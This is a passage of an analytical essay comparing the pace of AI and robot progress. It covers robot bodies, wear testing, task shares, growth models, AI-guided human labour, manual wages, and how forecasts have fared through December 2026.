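Sanders answered that existing robot bodies are not good enough for most jobs, even with human-level AI in control. Human bodies heal, need little maintenance, last for decades, have many sensitive sensors and use little energy. He also pointed out that remotely operated robots are rare. Christiano then explained that by "powerful" he meant AI well beyond human level, and he assumed human-level AI would need cheap human-like bodies. They therefore disagree less about robots than it first appeared, since both expect the body to matter for AI at about human level.

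Later experiments partly support each of them. Physical Intelligence's household robots show that better software can make up for a crude hand. But the woman who lit a match with numb fingertips was much slower than usual, even with a fully human mind. A robot with a clever controller and a poor body may be able to do a job, but not as cheaply as a person, and the contest's definition requires both.

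Christiano also objected to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose five independent factors each have an even chance of being favourable, and success depends on their total. The chance that all five are favourable is 1 in 32, or 3%, but the chance that the total is favourable is 50%, because a very good result on one factor can offset a poor result on another. Better AI can partly make up for a worse robot body, and vice versa, but it can't make up for a motor that burns out, so the right method lies somewhere between adding and multiplying.

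The learning step also depends on physical work. Sanders expected AI to need a lot of real-world practice, since simulators only help if they match reality and self-driving car companies had spent billions collecting data on roads. Christiano replied that people master most physical skills within ten years and learn to operate an unfamiliar machine within tens of hours. He thought AI might need about 10,000 successive rounds of practice, judging by existing training methods, with many copies practising at once in each round. For a task that takes an hour, that is 10,000 hours, or a little over a year.

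Christiano considered automated research more important than any of this. He argued that a person can learn to do research with 20 years of experience, so an AI that learned no better but ran ten times faster would need two years. If physical work proved extremely hard to automate, AIs that do research could work on that problem too. Sanders suggested that they disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed.

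### Why robots may improve more slowly than AI

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, predicts that rapid physical growth will start later than rapid growth in AI capabilities and be slower at first. Forethought calls the piece a rough note. The title refers to a loop in which robots build factories that build more and better robots.

On this account, physical growth starts later because thinking tasks are easier to automate. Companies already hold a lot of data on office work, such as documents and meeting notes, whereas physical data is expensive to collect. Physical growth is also slower, because robots improve more slowly and take longer to make. A company that trains a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but one that designed a perfect humanoid would need years to build millions.

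Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. At these rates, chips and algorithms together would improve about 180-fold over five years, and robots between 2.4-fold and 32-fold.

Once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, Forethought expects the number of robots to double in about a year. In one of its calculations, a manual worker earns $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive per hour does the work of six workers, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. The cost of new factories lengthens the payback time, and free AI labour in design and management shortens it again.

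That calculation assumes an excellent body. A robot that works around the clock at 0.4 times a person's speed does the work of 1.2 people, worth $48,000 a year, so it takes 25 months, or about 18,000 hours of running, to earn $100,000. If it wears out sooner, it never pays for its own replacement. At the average humanoid price in early 2026, under $30,000, it would need about 5,400 hours. Durability therefore determines both whether the loop can run and how fast.

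Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that better AI alone cannot remove the limits of robot hands. An average man can lift 20 kg in each hand, while the Shadow hand, a well-known research model, can carry 4 kg. Many robot hands have fewer than a hundred touch sensors. Perfect software would let hands like these do some useful jobs, but not all manual work.

Some of that evidence is out of date. The 2026 Atlas hand bears more than 45 kg, and the best artificial fingertips resolve finer detail than skin does. The magazine's point about testing has held up better. AI can propose a new sensor layout or artificial muscle, but somebody has to build it and test how it performs after a month of hard use. The magazine describes projects supported by ARIA, a British research funder, including fluid-filled artificial muscles and magnetic replacements for gearboxes. All of them depend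 on materials whose behaviour researchers have to measure.

Wear tests are especially hard to speed up. Testing a hand for 20,000 hours takes 2.3 years of nonstop running. An AI company could run 100 hands for a month and collect 73,000 hours of data, but no hand would have run for more than 730 hours, so the test would miss any fault that appears after 5,000 hours. Engineers can accelerate wear with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they then have to show that the parts fail in the same way as in ordinary use.

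A reader of the magazine replied that robot control should be easy after an explosion in AI capabilities, because people learn to operate remote-controlled robots within hours and such AI would do at least as well. This is a good answer to doubts about software, but it doesn't address wear or the lack of force feedback that hampers human operators.

### How much of the work needs hands

To grow quickly, an AI-run economy would need mines, power plants, chip factories and machine shops far more than restaurants. One breakdown of the human work in these industries, weighting each task by the number of people who do it, gives the following shares.

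| What the task requires | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| No body on site, or no longer necessary | 53% |
| Controlling a vehicle or machine, such as a crane | 6% |
| Looking, measuring or reading instruments | 8% |
| Moving around and using hands | 33% |

General AI could take over the work in the second and third rows with cameras, sensors and electronic controls, without a humanoid. Half of the hands-on work takes place in factories, about a third takes place outdoors, and the rest (about 6% of all the work) is installation, maintenance and repair. The same analysis includes a guess that today's machines, even with general AI, couldn't do a few percent of all tasks, including plugging in connectors by feel, routing floppy cables and the most delicate handling.

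The research group Epoch AI got a less favourable figure for the US economy as a whole. It used an AI model to label every task in a government database of occupations, and only 34% were labelled as possible to do from home. The figures differ partly because Epoch AI asked what a person with a computer could do at home, while the breakdown of heavy industry assumes that companies install sensors and controls, and leaves out tasks that a robot-building economy would not need.

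A simple model shows how much the remaining work limits growth. Suppose that all tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, so that a factory with twice as much design work but no more assembly produces nothing extra. A share s of the work still needs people. If a fraction m of the displaced workers move to that work, output can grow by a factor of

(s + m(1 − s)) / s

If s is 0.33 and everyone moves into this work, 100 people do it for every 33 who did before. Output then roughly triples, provided AI and machines also triple everything else.

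| Share that still needs people | No one moves | Half of displaced workers move | All move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 33% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5% | 1 | 10.5 | 20 |

Robots that cut the remaining share from 33% to 5% therefore matter more than earlier automation. The middle column may be more realistic than the last, because many office workers cannot or will not take manual jobs.

Real economies are more flexible than this, since people can buy more of what has become cheap. Epoch AI used a standard production function:

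Y = [0.34R^ρ + 0.66N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is remote work and N is all other work, each set to 1 at the start. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. In Epoch AI's pessimistic case it is 0.5, so ρ is −1. As AI makes R very large, the first term approaches zero and Y approaches N/0.66. If half of the displaced workers move into non-remote work, N rises to 1.26 and output nearly doubles, to 1.9. With an elasticity of 10, output grows more than tenfold.

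Epoch AI considers the optimistic case more likely, mainly because US output fell by only about 9% in early 2020 while roughly a third of workers switched to working from home. This is weak evidence because the pandemic did not test whether more office work can replace manual work. Most of those workers kept doing the same tasks at home, while other people still stocked shelves and repaired power lines in person.

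*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and calls the unautomated ones "weak links". In its model, fitted to US history, automation makes output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would be under steady growth. These figures are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. They also assume that automation continues gradually, as it has historically, so they are of little use for predicting what would happen if AI took over all remote work within a few years.

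Task shares can also mislead because, as Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, they treat the tasks in a job as separable. A mechanic often finds a fault by loosening a bolt and feeling how it turns, so giving the diagnosis to AI may not save much of the mechanic's time.

Distance causes a similar problem. If machines take over 95% of the work at a site with 20 workers, one person can do the rest. At a remote pumping station with two workers, the same automation leaves a tenth of one person's work, but someone may still have to live nearby, in which case output per worker only doubles. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes this point about a mine in Chile in a debate with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

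### People as the hands of AI

If general AI arrives first, it could direct physical work without robots, because billions of people already have excellent hands. A worker could wear a camera and an earpiece, and software could use the video to explain the next step and spot mistakes. Forethought expects this kind of guided work to come before factories that run without people, because it requires no new hardware.

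Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. More productive workers would contribute a factor of two, better-run organisations a factor of three, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones another factor of two. The estimate relies on comparisons between average and top performers. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms produce about three times as much as the average firm.

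The tenfold estimate is probably too high. Top firms may owe part of their lead to better workers, in which case multiplying the first two factors counts the same advantage twice. They may also have newer machines, which instructions through an earpiece can't replace. Instructions don't replace practice either, so a beginner who hears exactly how to weld a pipe will still make bad welds at first.

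Even a much smaller gain would weaken the case that general AI needs robots immediately. If directed workers were twice as productive at the 33% of tasks that need hands, and everyone moved to those tasks, output could grow sixfold instead of threefold.

Lee thinks AI could run a whole society by directing human workers a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a competitive cost, but he hopes people would refuse. Cotra suggests that thousands of workers might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee expects it would take tens of millions of people, because awkward jobs such as climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors are spread all over the world.

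Small trials of AI management have already begun. Wiblin describes a café and a shop in which AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These trials test management more than manual skill, since café workers already know how to make coffee.

### Redesigning work for machines

Changing a job can reduce the dexterity a robot needs. Tapered pins can guide two parts into line, so assembly no longer depends on feel. A machine can hold a screwdriver bit without fingers and detect a crossed thread from the torque. Repair crews can swap a whole module and send the broken one to a workshop, where a robot has light and space to repair it. Lee suggests that robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if companies put bigger knobs on machines.

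In garment factories, a special-purpose machine can get around a weakness of general-purpose hands. Humanoids struggle to separate two layers of fabric, but robots from the sewing-technology company Aitu already handle fabric in Chinese factories, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

Investors are backing both approaches. *Physical AI*, by the investor Chamath Palihapitiya (not the survey of robot hands with the same main title), reports a $1.7 billion investment in Travis Kalanick's company Atoms. Kalanick wants to build industrial machines that each do one job, and thinks humanoids suit small-scale work in places made for people.

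Redesign is slow when companies wait for old equipment to wear out. If equipment lasts 25 years and owners replace it at a steady rate, only 40% is new after ten years. If an economy's stock of equipment doubles every year, the old equipment is at most an eighth of the total after three years. Fast growth would therefore solve much of the problem of workplaces built for human hands, but that growth has to begin in those workplaces.

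Some work would remain. For example, machines that cut, strip and crimp wires still cannot route a complete wiring harness. Existing buildings will also need repairs behind walls and under floors for decades, however new ones are designed.

### What happens to manual wages

If AI takes over office work while robots lag, manual labor becomes scarce by comparison and its pay should rise. Competition from displaced office workers looking for manual jobs would tend to lower that pay.

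*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models both effects in the United States. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages end up 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in all other occupations. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, partly because changing occupation is difficult. That difficulty also protects manual workers from competition. The researchers attach no probability to the scenario, and their model leaves out advances in robotics.

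Higher manual wages would make robots more attractive. A 34% rise would take a wage of $25 an hour to $33.50. The $20,000 robot in the earlier cost example needs a human supervisor 10% of the time, so the cost of having it do an hour's worth of human work would rise too, but only by about $2, to $23.38. If general AI took over the supervision at negligible cost, that would fall to $15. Mediocre robots would therefore pay for themselves sooner if general AI arrived first.

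Once robots can do a job, their cost limits what an employer will pay a person to do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on. In this model, total wages stay at least as high as before general AI, but their share of the economy shrinks toward zero as computing power expands.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) modifies Restrepo's model by making physical work much harder to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are hard for computers. In Bara's example, AI automates thinking work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years, and workers receive half of all income in between.

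The 80-year gap depends on Bara's assumptions that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of thinking, and that computing power grows by about 22% a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink to about 23 years. The example also treats physical work purely as a computing problem, while much of what holds robots back is touch, strength and wear. It supports the general claim that manual workers keep their bargaining power while robots lag, but it can't be used to predict how long that will last.

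### Cheap robots with narrower software

Robots could also spread without general AI. RethinkX, a research group that forecasts technological change, argues that a machine only needs to be good at its own job, as chess programs are. Remote operators could handle the tasks that the software can't do yet.

*What Would You Do if Labor Was Free?*, a post on the robotics blog It Can Think, argues that price is no longer the main barrier, since several start-ups have announced general-purpose robots for less than $10,000. It predicts that much of the demand will come from work that nobody does today because labour costs too much, such as mending old shoes or repainting road markings every month. A slow robot suits many of these jobs because it doesn't have to compete with a person.

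Lee also expects narrower machines to spread first, but thinks they will keep needing people. A specialised robot that does 95% to 99% of a job, with a person to bring parts and fix breakdowns, is often cheaper than a humanoid that does everything. He is cautious about how fast robots will spread because of sidewalk delivery robots. These seemed ready to spread everywhere when he visited the company Starship, but six years later they had not, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough.

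### The record to December 2026

So far, AI has advanced faster than robots, as Forethought predicted. Coding models can build a whole application from a single request. Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence in August 2026 and found impressive signs of acceleration but a remaining gap in messy, real-world tasks. General AI in the remote-work sense has not arrived, but it is much closer than it was in 2023.

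Robots have become cheap before becoming capable. Several humanoids already meet the price condition that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set for 2043, but *Physical AI* cites Anthropic research finding that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of US work time. Lowering the price of the body was evidently easier than making robots capable. RethinkX is right that narrow robots can spread before general AI arrives, but these robots have not yet spread far.

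Tesla began early production in October 2026 on a line designed for a million Optimus robots a year, even though the robot's hands were still unfinished. IDC's shipment forecast for 2030 implies that humanoid production will roughly double every year. If that growth continued, annual production would reach the 40 million robots in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's scenario in about 2036. Cotra thinks such a trend is worth extrapolating once everyone agrees that the robots are good enough. Lee replies that a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week will not sell, however many a factory can make.

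Cotra and Lee accordingly differ on when AI and its machines could keep running and growing without any people, which is harder to achieve than either general AI or cheap robots alone. Cotra puts the chance at more than 50% within ten years, partly because she thinks robots lack good brains more than good bodies. Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports predictions that are easier to check. Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, AI more competent than any human expert, in 2027. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to control robots well enough by next year to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Folding laundry needs little touch, so success would be stronger evidence about the robots' software than about their hands.
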